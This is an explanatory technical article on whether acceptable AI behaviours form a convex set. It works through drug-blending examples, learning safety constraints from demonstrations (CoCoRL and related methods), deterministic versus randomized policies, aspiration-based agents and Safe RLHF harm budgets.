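# Is the set of acceptable AI behaviors convex, and does it matter?

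## What convexity means and four ways to blend two behaviors

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A filled disc is convex, but a crescent is not, because the line between its tips crosses the gap. Convexity matters in AI safety because several methods treat the acceptable behaviors of an AI system as a convex set. They start from behaviors that people have judged acceptable and assume that anything between them is acceptable too. Whether that assumption holds depends on what the designer averages and in which space, because those choices determine what "between" means. The question comes up in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and also when designers merge two models or pool many people's preferences.

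### Convex sets

A convex combination of points x₁, …, xₖ is a weighted average θ₁x₁ + … + θₖxₖ whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. The convex combinations of two points form the line segment between them. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* defines a convex set as one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. Such a set also contains every convex combination of three or more of its points, because a weighted average of many points can be computed by averaging two at a time.

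The convex hull of some points is the smallest convex set that contains them. If the points are pins in a board, a rubber band stretched around them all encloses the hull. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, given by one linear inequality aᵀx ≤ b. On a sheet of paper, the boundary is a straight line. A polytope is a bounded region formed by the intersection of finitely many half-spaces. The triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs three: x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 1.

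Intersections of convex sets are convex. If two points satisfy both rule A and rule B, and each rule defines a convex region, then every point between them also satisfies both rules. A union of convex sets may not be convex. For example, two discs that do not touch are each convex, but a line from one to the other passes through points in neither disc. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) notes that the logical operation "and" preserves convexity, while "or" may destroy it. A specification that requires behavior to meet every rule is therefore convex if each rule is, but one that accepts any of several approved patterns may not be convex even if each pattern is.

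### Why designers want convexity

To apply this to an AI system, we first have to represent its behavior as points. One way is to use its policy, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines as a map from states to probability distributions over actions. With finitely many states and actions, a policy is a list of numbers. Another kind of point is a neural network's hidden state, the vector of internal activations it computes at a given layer. Researchers often train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on hidden states to detect some property, such as whether a request is dangerous. The probe has a single flat boundary, so the region it labels safe is a half-space.

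If behaviors are represented as points and the safe set is convex, every point on the segment between two safe points is also safe. The same is true of every point in the convex hull of twenty safe points, so a few examples can guarantee the safety of infinitely many untested cases. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee of this kind for constrained Markov decision processes, which are sequential decision problems where an agent maximizes reward while keeping expected costs under set limits. Convexity also makes optimization easier. When the objective and the constraints are both convex, any local minimum is a global one (Wu, 2019, *Convex Sets*), so an algorithm that keeps improving its answer cannot get stuck at a poor one. People mostly handle non-convex problems case by case. It is also easy to test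 whether a point lies in a polytope, because a program only has to evaluate one linear inequality per facet. Any point outside violates at least one inequality, which shows the designer where the problem is. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) applies this sort of check to features of a language model's hidden states.

There is also modest evidence that convex regions are easier to learn. Tětková and colleagues studied networks for images, wrist-sensor recordings, speech, text and blood-cell pictures. After further training, the networks tended to be better at recognizing classes that had occupied more convex regions in the pretrained network, but the correlation was only about 0.24.

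### Two drugs, two days, four blends

Suppose a system treats patients over two days and has two plans. Plan XX gives drug X on both days, and plan YY gives drug Y on both days. Each plan is safe, but the drugs are harmful together and neither clears the body overnight, so switching drugs on the second day (XY or YX) harms the patient.

Some real pairs of drugs are like this. Monoamine oxidase inhibitors and selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs) both treat depression, but *Interactions of antidepressants with concomitant medications* warns that taking them together can cause serotonin syndrome, which can be fatal. Patients should also wait when switching drugs. According to *Pharmacological Monotherapy for Depressive Disorders*, they should wait at least 14 days after stopping a monoamine oxidase inhibitor before starting another antidepressant, and five weeks after stopping the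 SSRI fluoxetine before starting a monoamine oxidase inhibitor.

In a **coin-toss mixture**, the system picks one of the two plans at random at the start and follows it throughout. Half the patients get XX, half get YY, and nobody is harmed. A biased coin changes the proportions but still harms nobody. *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) describes mixture policies that work this way and notes that the probability of each state and action under the mixture is the weighted average of the probabilities under the original policies. Expected harm averages in the same way, so if it is zero under both plans, it is zero under the mixture.

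**Step-by-step mixture.** The system tosses a coin each day to choose between X and Y. Over two days, a fair coin makes the sequences XX, XY, YX and YY equally likely. XY and YX are harmful, so a patient is harmed with probability 1/2. If the coin favors X with probability p, the probability of harm is 2p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 but still 0.32 when p is 0.8. Longer treatments are worse. With a fair coin over ten days, only one patient in 512 stays on a single drug.

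A lemma in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) helps explain why the two mixtures differ so much even though they use the same two plans in the same proportions. It shows that a policy that randomizes at every step behaves, statistically, like a single toss at the start among several policies that do not randomize. In the drug example, mixing the two plans step by step is therefore like a single toss among four plans, including XY and YX, which nobody approved.

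A step-by-step mixture is also harder to optimize than a coin-toss mixture. *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in Markov Decision Processes* (Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, 2018) starts from a set of policies that someone already considers reasonably good or safe and looks for the best step-by-step mixture of them. It proves that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm solves every instance efficiently unless P equals NP. The proof constructs a case in which the expected loss is quadratic in the mixing weights, just as 2p(1 − p) is quadratic in p. With a coin-toss mixture, the expected loss is linear in the weights, so it is minimized by putting all the weight on the policy with the lowest expected loss.

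**Pointwise average.** The system averages the treatments themselves, giving every patient half a dose of X and half a dose of Y each day. Nothing is randomized, so every patient takes both drugs and is harmed.

A half-and-half mix is not always this bad. Loewe additivity, a standard pharmacological model of two drugs that do not interact, assumes that one drug can replace the other at some exchange rate. If a dose x* of the first drug and a dose y* of the second have the same effect alone, then every pair of doses on the straight line x/x* + y/y* = 1 has that effect too. Half of each would then be as safe as a full dose of either. Lederer, Dijkstra and Heskes (2018), in *Additive Dose Response Models*, found that the consistency condition behind this model mostly fails, even in two sets of screening data on combinations classed as non-interactive. So a designer who wants to average two actions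 needs to know something about how they act together, not just that each is safe alone.

The fourth blend **averages the objectives** or preferences behind the plans, rather than the plans themselves, and then optimizes the average. Suppose two physicians score treatments. The first gives 3 points for drug X on day one and 1 point for X on day two. The second gives 1 point for drug Y on day one and 3 points for Y on day two. Neither has thought to deduct points for combining the drugs, because neither one's favorite plan combines them.

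| Plan | First physician | Second physician | Average | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XX | 4 | 0 | 2 | no |
| XY | 3 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| YX | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| YY | 0 | 4 | 2 | no |

Each physician alone would choose a safe plan, but the average has a clear winner, XY, which harms every patient. This failure differs from that of the pointwise average because the outcome is a pure plan that neither physician would have picked, rather than a compromise in the ordinary sense. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains the geometry by representing each policy as a record of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Together, these records form a polytope, the convex hull of the records of the policies that never randomize. Every reward is a linear function on that polytope, so it always reaches its maximum at some corner. As the weights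 on two rewards shift, the best policy can jump from one corner to another, and the new corner need not be close to the old ones.

One remedy is for both physicians to deduct 10 points for combining the drugs. The average then also deducts 10, XY falls to −7, and the two safe plans tie for first place. Another is for the system to optimize only over plans that someone has approved. Averaging objectives is safe in this example if either the objectives or the list of permitted plans already rules out combining the drugs.

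### Convexity depends on the coordinates

Whether a set of behaviors is convex depends on how we measure the behaviors, but some changes of measurement don't affect it. Affine changes, which stretch, rotate, skew or shift a space, keep straight lines straight and send midpoints to midpoints, so a convex set stays convex, as Tětková and colleagues prove. For example, switching from milligrams to grams can't make a convex safe set non-convex.

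Nonlinear changes can. Take a drug for which the dose rate multiplied by the hours of infusion must not exceed 16 milligrams. Eight milligrams an hour for two hours is allowed, and so is two milligrams an hour for eight hours. Their average, five milligrams an hour for five hours, delivers 25 milligrams and breaks the limit. Now plot the logarithms of rate and duration instead. The rule becomes log(rate) + log(hours) ≤ log 16, which is a half-space, and the midpoint of the two treatments is four milligrams an hour for four hours: exactly 16. The set of permitted treatments has not changed, but the meaning of "halfway" has. (Some nonlinear maps do preserve convexity. Boyd and Vandenberghe give the example of dividing all the other coordinates by one positive coordinate, roughly what a pinhole camera does.)

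*Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity* (Fatkhullin, He and colleagues, 2025) studies problems that look non-convex but become convex under some invertible change of variables, and lists safe reinforcement learning among the applications. The right change of variables is often unknown or hard to compute, so the paper's algorithms work in the original variables. They still provably approach the best solution, provided the hidden convex form exists.

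Reinforcement learning has a known and useful change of variables, from the policy to its occupancy measure, which records the state-and-action frequencies that form the polytope above. *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024) points out that a cost can be non-convex in the policy but convex in the occupancy measure. Averaging two policies state by state produces the step-by-step mixture, while averaging their occupancy measures produces the frequencies of the coin-toss mixture. A designer who chooses between working with policies and working with occupancy measures therefore also chooses a blend, perhaps without noticing.

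The description also has to include whatever causes the harm. If the "state" in the drug example is only the day, the coin-toss and step-by-step mixtures have identical occupancy measures, with X given half the time on each day. Yet the step-by-step mixture harms half the patients, while the coin-toss mixture harms none. Their occupancy measures differ only if the state includes yesterday's drug.

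Neural networks change coordinates at every layer, mostly in nonlinear ways, so a region can be convex at one layer and not at another. Tětková and colleagues tested this by taking pairs of hidden states that a network assigned to the same class and placing ten evenly spaced points on the line between them. They then ran the rest of the network on each point and counted how many kept the class. In a pretrained network for recognizing physical activity from wrist sensors, about 80% of the points kept the class at the first layer they measured and 100% at the last. The result at the last layer was guaranteed because the final classifier compares linear scores, which always divides that layer into convex regions, whether or not the classifier's answers are right. So if the region a network labels "safe" is convex in its last layer, that is no evidence that the inputs that really are safe form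 a convex set there.

### Two errors of a convex model

A designer might use a convex model even when the true set is not convex. For example, let the point (x, y) represent one day's doses of two drugs, X and Y, where 1 is a full dose. If any amount of either drug up to a full dose is safe alone but any mixture is unsafe, the safe set is an L along the two axes, from (1, 0) through the origin to (0, 1).

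The convex hull of these safe doses is the triangle from earlier, with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Apart from the two arms of the L, every point in it combines the drugs, so nearly the whole triangle is unsafe, even though every example used to build it was correct. More safe examples would not help, because adding points never shrinks a hull, and the unsafe points already inside would stay there.

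A cautious designer might instead look for a convex piece inside the true set. The largest such piece is a single arm of the L, say X alone. That model allows no harmful combination, but it forbids every dose of Y, even for a patient who cannot tolerate X. A badly placed boundary can make both errors. The rule x + y ≤ 0.8 permits 0.4 of each drug, which is harmful, and forbids a full dose of X, which is harmless.

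A convex model of a non-convex set must include some unsafe points, exclude some safe ones, or both, because a model that did neither would be the set itself, which isn't convex. The designer can choose which error to risk, and the choice may be easy when one could injure someone and the other makes the system less useful. The designer can instead use two convex regions, "X alone" or "Y alone". This describes the drug example exactly, but somebody has to know that there are two regions and where they are, and the system has to search each one separately.

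## Learning a safe set from safe demonstrations

A designer who cannot write down every safety rule may still be able to collect examples of people following the rules. For example, nobody has a complete list of what careful drivers do, but recordings of careful drivers are easy to get. However, drivers have different destinations and different tastes in speed and comfort, so it is hard to tell which habits come from the rules and which from the driver's own preferences. Lindner and colleagues proposed Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL) for this situation. It relies on coin-toss mixtures. If two ways of driving both keep within the limits, then choosing between them at random before setting off does too.

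### Why a mixture of safe policies is safe

CoCoRL assumes a constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, which together determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent earns a reward and incurs costs c₁, …, cₙ, each between 0 and 1 per step. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later steps count for less, so a cost incurred after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ. The expected discounted total of cost j under policy π is Jⱼ(π). The policy is safe if Jⱼ(π) ≤ ξⱼ for every j, where ξⱼ is the limit on that cost.

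A policy's occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. With γ = 0.9, the entries always add up to 10, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Most realistic problems have too many states to list, so designers describe each step by a few features, such as whether a car is speeding. A policy's feature expectations are the expected discounted totals of these features. Lindner and colleagues assume that each cost is a weighted sum of the features, with weights the learner does not know.

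If π₁ and π₂ are both safe, with occupancy measures μ₁ and μ₂, then the coin-toss mixture that chooses π₁ with probability λ is also safe. The proof takes four lines.

1. Each visit to a pair (s, a) costs cⱼ(s, a), so the expected cost of any policy is Jⱼ = Σ μ(s, a) cⱼ(s, a). This is linear in μ.
2. The mixture's occupancy measure is λμ₁ + (1 − λ)μ₂. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) proves this by treating the two results of the toss separately and weighting each by its probability.
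3. Putting line 2 into line 1 gives an expected cost of λJⱼ(π₁) + (1 − λ)Jⱼ(π₂) for the mixture.
4. Both Jⱼ(π₁) and Jⱼ(π₂) are at most ξⱼ, so the mixture's cost is at most λξⱼ + (1 − λ)ξⱼ = ξⱼ. The same holds for every j.

The argument also works with feature expectations in place of occupancy measures, because the costs are linear in those too.

For example, take two drivers, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a limit of 2 each on speeding and tailgating. The entries are expected discounted numbers of steps, and for simplicity no step involves both speeding and tailgating.

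| | Normal driving | Speeding | Too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 7.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Driver B | 8.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| A with probability 1/4, B with probability 3/4 | 8.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Limit | none | 2 | 2 |

The mixture's speeding total is 1.8/4 + 3(0.2)/4 = 0.6, and its total for driving too close is 0.4/4 + 3(1.6)/4 = 1.3. Whatever the coin's odds, neither total can exceed the larger of the two drivers' totals for that behavior.

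### From demonstrations to a safe set

CoCoRL computes the feature expectations of every demonstration and takes their convex hull. By the lemma, any policy whose feature expectations lie in the hull is safe, even if it is an entirely new policy rather than a mixture of the demonstrations.

With a third driver, C, who never speeds or gets too close, the hull becomes a triangle. Writing u for speeding and v for driving too close, its corners are the three drivers, at (1.8, 0.4), (0.2, 1.6) and (0, 0). Three inequalities describe it: 3u + 4v ≤ 7, 2u ≤ 9v and v ≤ 8u. Each works like a cost with a limit. The first assigns 3 points to a speeding step and 4 to a step too close, and caps the expected total at 7. Replacing the unknown constraints in the original environment with these three gives what Lindner and colleagues call the inferred problem. A designer can then supply any new reward, such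 as one for reaching a new destination, and run a standard constrained reinforcement learning algorithm.

The inferred constraints are stricter than the true ones, sometimes in odd ways. The triangle excludes a driver with totals (1.8, 1.6), who would be safe. It also excludes one at (1, 0), who speeds a little and never gets too close, because none of the three demonstrators drove like that. Still, the hull is the largest set that the demonstrations can guarantee is safe. All three drivers also satisfy the inferred constraints, so those constraints might be the true ones, in which case every policy outside the triangle would be unsafe. Any method that permits more policies therefore needs additional assumptions.

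One possible extra assumption is that each demonstrator is optimal for some reward that is linear in the features, and that future tasks come from the same distribution of rewards. The loss from using the hull instead of the true safe set then goes to zero as demonstrations accumulate. The speed depends on how many corners the true set has. If it has at most N corners, the chance of any loss is below δ after log(δ/N)/log(1 − δ/N) demonstrations. For 16 corners and δ = 0.05, that is about 1,840. The number of corners can grow quickly with the number of features, roughly as n^(d/2) for n constraints and d features.

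Optimal demonstrations can also show that some policies are unsafe. Suppose a policy would have served a demonstrator's purpose better than what the demonstrator did, whatever that purpose was. That policy must break a rule, because otherwise the demonstrator would have chosen it. Lindner and colleagues use this reasoning to divide policies into known safe, known unsafe and undecided, and suggest asking for new demonstrations in the undecided region.

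All this assumes exact feature expectations, but in practice the designer estimates them from recorded runs. Under the paper's bound, if each of k demonstrated policies has more than d log(nk/δ)/(2ε²(1 − γ)) runs, then with probability at least 1 − δ no policy in the estimated hull exceeds a limit by more than ε. The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality but fails to square the amount by which one run can change the estimate. Restoring the square, and using the assumption that each cost is at most 1 per step, changes the threshold to log(nk/δ)/(2ε²(1 − γ)²). With d = 4 features, n = 4 constraints, k = 200 demonstrated policies, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the printed formula gives 775 runs per policy and the corrected one gives 1,937. The guarantee still holds, but it requires more data than the paper states whenever the number of features is below 1/(1 − γ).

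Either number is large for human demonstrators, who rarely repeat a trip hundreds of times in the same style. A more cautious option in the paper puts a confidence region around each estimate and keeps only the points that would be in the hull no matter where in those regions the true values lie. With few recordings, there may be no such points.

### Which average the lemma covers

Lindner and colleagues state the lemma as the convexity of a set of policies, but the lemma applies to averages of occupancy measures or feature expectations. Averaging action probabilities instead gives the step-by-step mixture, which can be unsafe. In the two-drug example, the state can record the day and yesterday's drug, with a cost of 1 for switching drugs and a cost limit of zero, which XX and YY both meet. Discounting is unnecessary over two days, so the occupancy measure is just the probability of each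 state and action.

| State | Drug given | XX | YY | Average | Share within the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | X | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Day 1 | Y | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Day 2, after X | X | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Day 2, after X | Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Day 2, after Y | X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Day 2, after Y | Y | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The last column turns the average back into a policy by dividing each entry by the total for its state. The probability of action a in state s is therefore μ(s, a)/Σ μ(s, a′), where the sum runs over all actions a′. The resulting policy is stationary, which means its choice depends only on the current state and not on the coin toss. On day one it gives X or Y with equal probability, and on day two it repeats yesterday's drug. This reproduces the coin-toss mixture exactly, with nobody switching drugs.

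Averaging the action probabilities gives the wrong result on day two. Plan YY specifies an action for every state, so it prescribes Y even after X, although a patient on that plan never receives X. A simple average gives this unused instruction the same weight as plan XX's instruction to continue with X, so half the patients switch. The occupancy measure weights each policy's choice by how often that policy reaches the state, so YY's choice after X gets zero weight.

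*Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* notes that a single policy can summarize any coin-toss mixture in this way. In longer problems, the single policy randomizes again at each visit to a state, so it may produce different sequences of events from the mixture. But the frequencies are the same, and the expected costs depend only on the frequencies.

### Deterministic policies

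The stationary policy above still has to randomize on day one. A deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, can produce only the four plans XX, XY, YX and YY. Two of these are safe, but none of the four has the mixture's occupancy measure, which is halfway between those of the two safe plans. So if the designer permits only deterministic policies, the safe set is two separate points.

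This can leave the agent with no acceptable policy. Suppose a hospital has enough of each drug to give every patient one day of it on average. XX and YY each use too much of one drug, while XY and YX use the right amounts but harm everyone. Tossing a coin between XX and YY meets both supply limits and harms nobody.

There are still good reasons to want deterministic policies. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that, under a randomized policy, changes lanes at random. Algorithms can efficiently find the best randomized policy under limits on expected costs, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, so the paper offers efficient approximations.

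Some continuous problems avoid the conflict. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) considers environments where any one exact state has zero probability, both at the start and at every later step. In these environments, deterministic policies can achieve every combination of expected reward and cost that randomized ones can, so the set of achievable combinations is convex again. Roughly speaking, the environment provides the randomness that a policy would otherwise get from a coin flip. For example, a fixed rule can choose an action based on a car's exact position in millimeters, which is unpredictable enough to split the cases in any proportion.

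### Why not infer a reward instead?

Most earlier work on learning constraints extends inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrated behavior optimal. Lindner and colleagues prove that optimizing the inferred reward can produce an unsafe policy. Their example has one state and two actions, a₁ and a₂, and only the first step counts. There are two costs. The first is 1 if the agent takes a₁ and 0 otherwise, the second is 1 if it takes a₂ and 0 otherwise, and a safe policy must keep the expected value of each at or below 1/2. The only safe policy therefore takes each action half the time. If one action had a higher inferred reward, taking the other half the time would not be optimal, so the two rewards must be equal. But then always taking a₁ is also optimal, and this makes the first cost 1, twice the limit.

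An algorithm that splits ties evenly would happen to choose the safe policy in this example. But the safe and unsafe policies earn the same inferred reward, and adding a new task's reward can break the tie. A shared penalty for bad actions also cannot always replace the constraints. Suppose one demonstrator values both actions equally and another gets 1 more from a₂. Both have to randomize evenly, because that is the only safe policy. Randomizing evenly is optimal for the first demonstrator only if the penalties on the two actions are equal, and for the second only if the penalty on a₂ is larger by 1, so no shared penalty works for both.

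The experiments compared CoCoRL with three versions of inverse reinforcement learning and an idealized imitation learner. The first version inferred a reward for each demonstration and averaged them, so that individual preferences might cancel out and leave the shared rules. The second inferred individual rewards and a shared penalty together. The third was given the true rewards and inferred only the penalty. The imitation learner stored the exact policies behind the demonstrations and picked the best one for each new task.

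The simpler environment was a 10 × 10 grid with 20 goal cells that gave rewards and 10 restricted cells, with four constraints on how often the agent could visit the latter. During training, one move in five was random. Lindner and colleagues ran 100 random seeds in three settings: the same kind of task (no transfer), new goal positions, and a grid without random moves. CoCoRL returned safe policies in all three and approached the best safe reward as it received more demonstrations. The inverse methods generally broke the constraints. Without transfer, the two that were not given the rewards became safe with enough demonstrations, but earned less than they could have. The imitation learner matched CoCoRL in the first two settings but was unsafe in the third, because the same policies visited the restricted cells at different rates without random moves. CoCoRL's constraints carried over because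 they limit the visits themselves, regardless of the policy.

The other environment was a simulated four-way intersection, with synthetic demonstrations and five random seeds per setting. The limits were 0.2 for speeding, 0.2 for driving too close, 0.05 for collisions and 0.1 for leaving the road, which the paper describes as rough shares of steps. CoCoRL was consistently safe and earned high rewards with about 200 demonstrations. It also learned to go straight from demonstrations of left and right turns, and stayed safe when aggressive drivers replaced the defensive ones around it. Sometimes the optimizer could not find a policy inside the hull, so the car stood still before the intersection, which is safe but earns no reward. The inverse methods mostly avoided crashes, which also lower the reward, but ignored speed limits and safe distances. The imitation learner did better than CoCoRL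 on familiar tasks, but it could not learn to go straight from demonstrations of turns and became unsafe among aggressive drivers.

These results are better evidence about the alternatives than about whether real safe sets are convex. In both environments, the costs were linear in the features by construction, so CoCoRL's safety already followed from the theorem, apart from estimation errors. In the driving test, the designers also restricted the learner to four features, which were the four bad events that the true constraints limited.

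### What if a feature is missing?

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, assuming that costs are linear in the features is not restrictive in theory, because the designer can use one feature for every pair of state and action. The grid has 100 cells and five actions, so this would take 500 features, and a hull needs many demonstrations to fill that many dimensions. In larger problems, the designer must choose a short list of features, and the learned set can then include unsafe behavior if a cost is not a weighted sum of those features.

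Suppose the designer of the drug system records only the number of days on X and the number of days on Y. Plan XX is then at (2, 0) and plan YY at (0, 2). Plan XY, which harms every patient, is at (1, 1), the exact midpoint. CoCoRL would certify it as safe. More demonstrations of XX and YY would not help, but a third feature that counts switches would. XX and YY then become (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), while XY becomes (1, 1, 1), which is outside the hull. So the designer need not know how bad switching is, or what the limit should be, but does have to suspect that switching might matter. (Applying the idea to language models adds the problem that the features themselves are learned.)

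The lemma also requires safety to be defined by limits on expected costs. A limit of zero, like the one on switching drugs, can express a rule that something must never happen. But finitely many runs cannot establish that a probability is exactly zero, and most practical limits are above zero. The driving experiment counted a policy as safe even with some collisions, and a policy can meet its limit on average while still carrying a small chance of something terrible.

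### Is a union of boxes convex?

In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) set out to make CoCoRL's constraints easier to read and less dependent on linear costs. They train a decision tree on the demonstrations. The tree covers the observed data with boxes, each defined by lower and upper bounds on some features, and a person can read it as a list of rules. Citing Lindner and colleagues, they say that the safe set is convex, and they argue that the tree produces a convex set because boxes are convex and unions preserve convexity.

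A union of convex sets is not always convex, as the paper's own example shows. An agent travels from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.9) around a forbidden area. The tree learns two boxes, one running from 0.1 to 0.7 horizontally and from 0.1 to 0.3 vertically, and the other from 0.7 to 0.9 horizontally and from 0.1 to 0.9 vertically. The points (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) are each in a box, but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) is in neither, and the extracted rules forbid it. If the learned set were convex, it would contain the straight line from start to goal, which runs through the forbidden area, so it would not describe this environment well.

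It is also a mistake to treat CoCoRL's points, which are expected totals over a whole run, like the tree's points, which are single moments. Tossing a coin to choose between a route to the left of an obstacle and one to the right never puts the agent inside the obstacle, so the lemma gives no reason to expect the safe positions to form a convex set.

The mistake has little effect on the algorithm. The next stage of the method assigns a penalty of 1 whenever the agent is outside the boxes and limits the expected total penalty. That total is linear in the occupancy measure whatever shape the boxes form, so the policies that meet the limit still have a convex set of occupancy measures. But Baert and colleagues' method lacks CoCoRL's guarantee, because its boxes may include unsafe moments that no demonstration visited. A policy that stays inside the boxes may therefore still break the true constraints.

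The experiments are consistent with that. In simulated robot tasks, an agent learning to push a box had an average true cost of 26.2 when its constraints were learned from another robot pushing a box, and 54.5 when they were learned from that robot moving to a goal. On recorded German highway traffic, the learned rules reduced collisions and kept cars on the road, but one rule pushed the car toward the left lane for no good reason. This flaw was found by reading the rule, which isn't possible with a hull in many dimensions.

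### Learning constraints without convexity

If a safe set is not convex, a learner needs another basis for judging cases that no demonstration covers, usually knowledge of what the demonstrator wanted. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's objective and has a simulator. If a robot arm took a long route, the learner samples shorter routes that the demonstrator could have taken. Each of these must break an unknown rule, or the demonstrator would have preferred it. An integer program then looks for an unsafe region, possibly a union of boxes, that touches every shorter route and no demonstrated one.

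This can recover obstacles that make the safe set non-convex, but the guarantee requires knowing an upper limit on the number of boxes. Chou and colleagues point out that this limit cannot be determined from data alone, since there may always be another obstacle that no demonstration came near. CoCoRL does not need this limit because it forbids everything outside the hull.

Much of the recent work involves a similar trade-off. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, represent the constraint with a neural network, which can take almost any shape, and require the agent to satisfy it at every step rather than on average. Their method learns a model of the environment from safe demonstrations and uses it to simulate nearby behavior with a higher reward. That behavior serves as synthetic evidence of what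 the constraint forbids, so no unsafe data has to be collected. In simulated control tasks, the method recovered constraints more accurately than earlier methods that learn from fixed datasets. But in the main setting the learner is given the reward, which CoCoRL does not need.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) also assumes a known reward. It alternates between training a policy to earn that reward and training a classifier to separate the states this policy visits from those the expert visits. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, use observable rewards and trade caution against high-reward behavior that may include unsafe steps. This is less strict than the hull but loses its safety guarantee.

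Other methods differ in what they learn. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns both the cost function and its limit from preference judgments. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) infers no costs and instead trains a policy to match the expert's occupancy measure. A policy that matched it exactly would also match every expected cost, but it would only copy one way of behaving, and the method doesn't identify which other ways are safe.

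### Choosing the acceptable region directly

A designer who knows which results are acceptable can skip the demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) lets the designer specify a convex target set of expected measurements and looks for a coin-toss mixture of policies whose expected measurements fall in that set. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, build a planning agent on the same idea. The designer chooses several quantities to track and a convex polytope of acceptable expected totals, called an aspiration. An example is buying ten apples or oranges, in any combination, for at most one euro each. Dima and colleagues designed the agent not to maximize anything, because an agent that pushes an imperfect objective to its extreme often does something nobody intended.

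From any state, the expected totals that the agent can still achieve form a convex polytope, whose corners are the expected totals of deterministic policies. If this polytope overlaps the aspiration, the agent can fulfill the aspiration. Computing the whole polytope would take a lot of computation, so the algorithm uses d + 1 reference policies, where d is the number of tracked quantities. With two quantities, the expected totals of the three reference policies form a triangle inside the polytope. In simulations with up to eight quantities, finding suitable reference policies took fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average.

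The agent then updates its aspiration as it acts. At each step, it picks one candidate action freely and others that would move the expected totals in different directions. For each candidate, it shifts the aspiration, and shrinks it if necessary, so that the aspiration fits what that action can achieve. It then finds probabilities for the candidates that bring the average back inside the original aspiration, with as much weight as possible on the free choice. The designer can use the free choice to pursue other safety criteria, such as avoiding side effects or staying close to a trusted default policy.

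If the set of acceptable totals is convex, an agent that gets an acceptable total in each possible next state also has an acceptable expected total. Suppose the environment moves to one of two states with equal probability. If every total from 0 to 1 is acceptable, the average of two acceptable totals is acceptable too. But if only 0 and 1 are acceptable, the agent may get 0 in one state and 1 in the other, for an unacceptable expected total of 1/2. An aspiration therefore can't express a requirement like "all apples or all oranges, but not a mixture".

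Even a convex aspiration limits only the expected total. Suppose the acceptable range is 4 to 6, the free choice can lead only to expected totals between 7 and 9, and a counteracting action only to totals between 0 and 3. The algorithm shifts the aspiration up to 7–9 for the free choice and down to 1–3 for the counteracting action, then tosses a fair coin to choose between them. The average is between 4 and 6, but once the agent has acted, its expected total is always too high or too low. Similarly, an agent could fulfill the shopping instruction by buying twenty pieces of fruit half the time and none the other half. Dima and colleagues suggest favoring actions that keep the variance low, which would make such extremes less likely, but their guarantee covers only the average.

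## Harm budgets measured on average and in the worst cases

Developers can also train a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm within a budget. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Safe RLHF*, and much of the later work modifies their method. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two responses they prefer, a second network learns to predict their preferences as a score, and the language model learns to earn high scores. That single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict.

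### Training under a harm budget

Dai and colleagues separated the two in four steps.

1. Crowdworkers judged whether each response was safe, meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They also ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, which gives response y to prompt x a score R(x, y). If one response scores D points more than another, the model puts the chance that people prefer it at 1/(1 + e^(−D)).
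3. The harmlessness rankings trained a cost model C(x, y) in the same way, with higher scores for more harmful responses. An extra term in the training objective pushed unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.
4. Reinforcement learning then maximized E[R] − λ(E[C] − b), where b is the limit on expected cost. The Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of harm. If λ is 2, a response that is one point more harmful has to be two points more helpful to be worth giving. The algorithm keeps adjusting this price, raising it when the average cost is above b and lowering it when the average is below.

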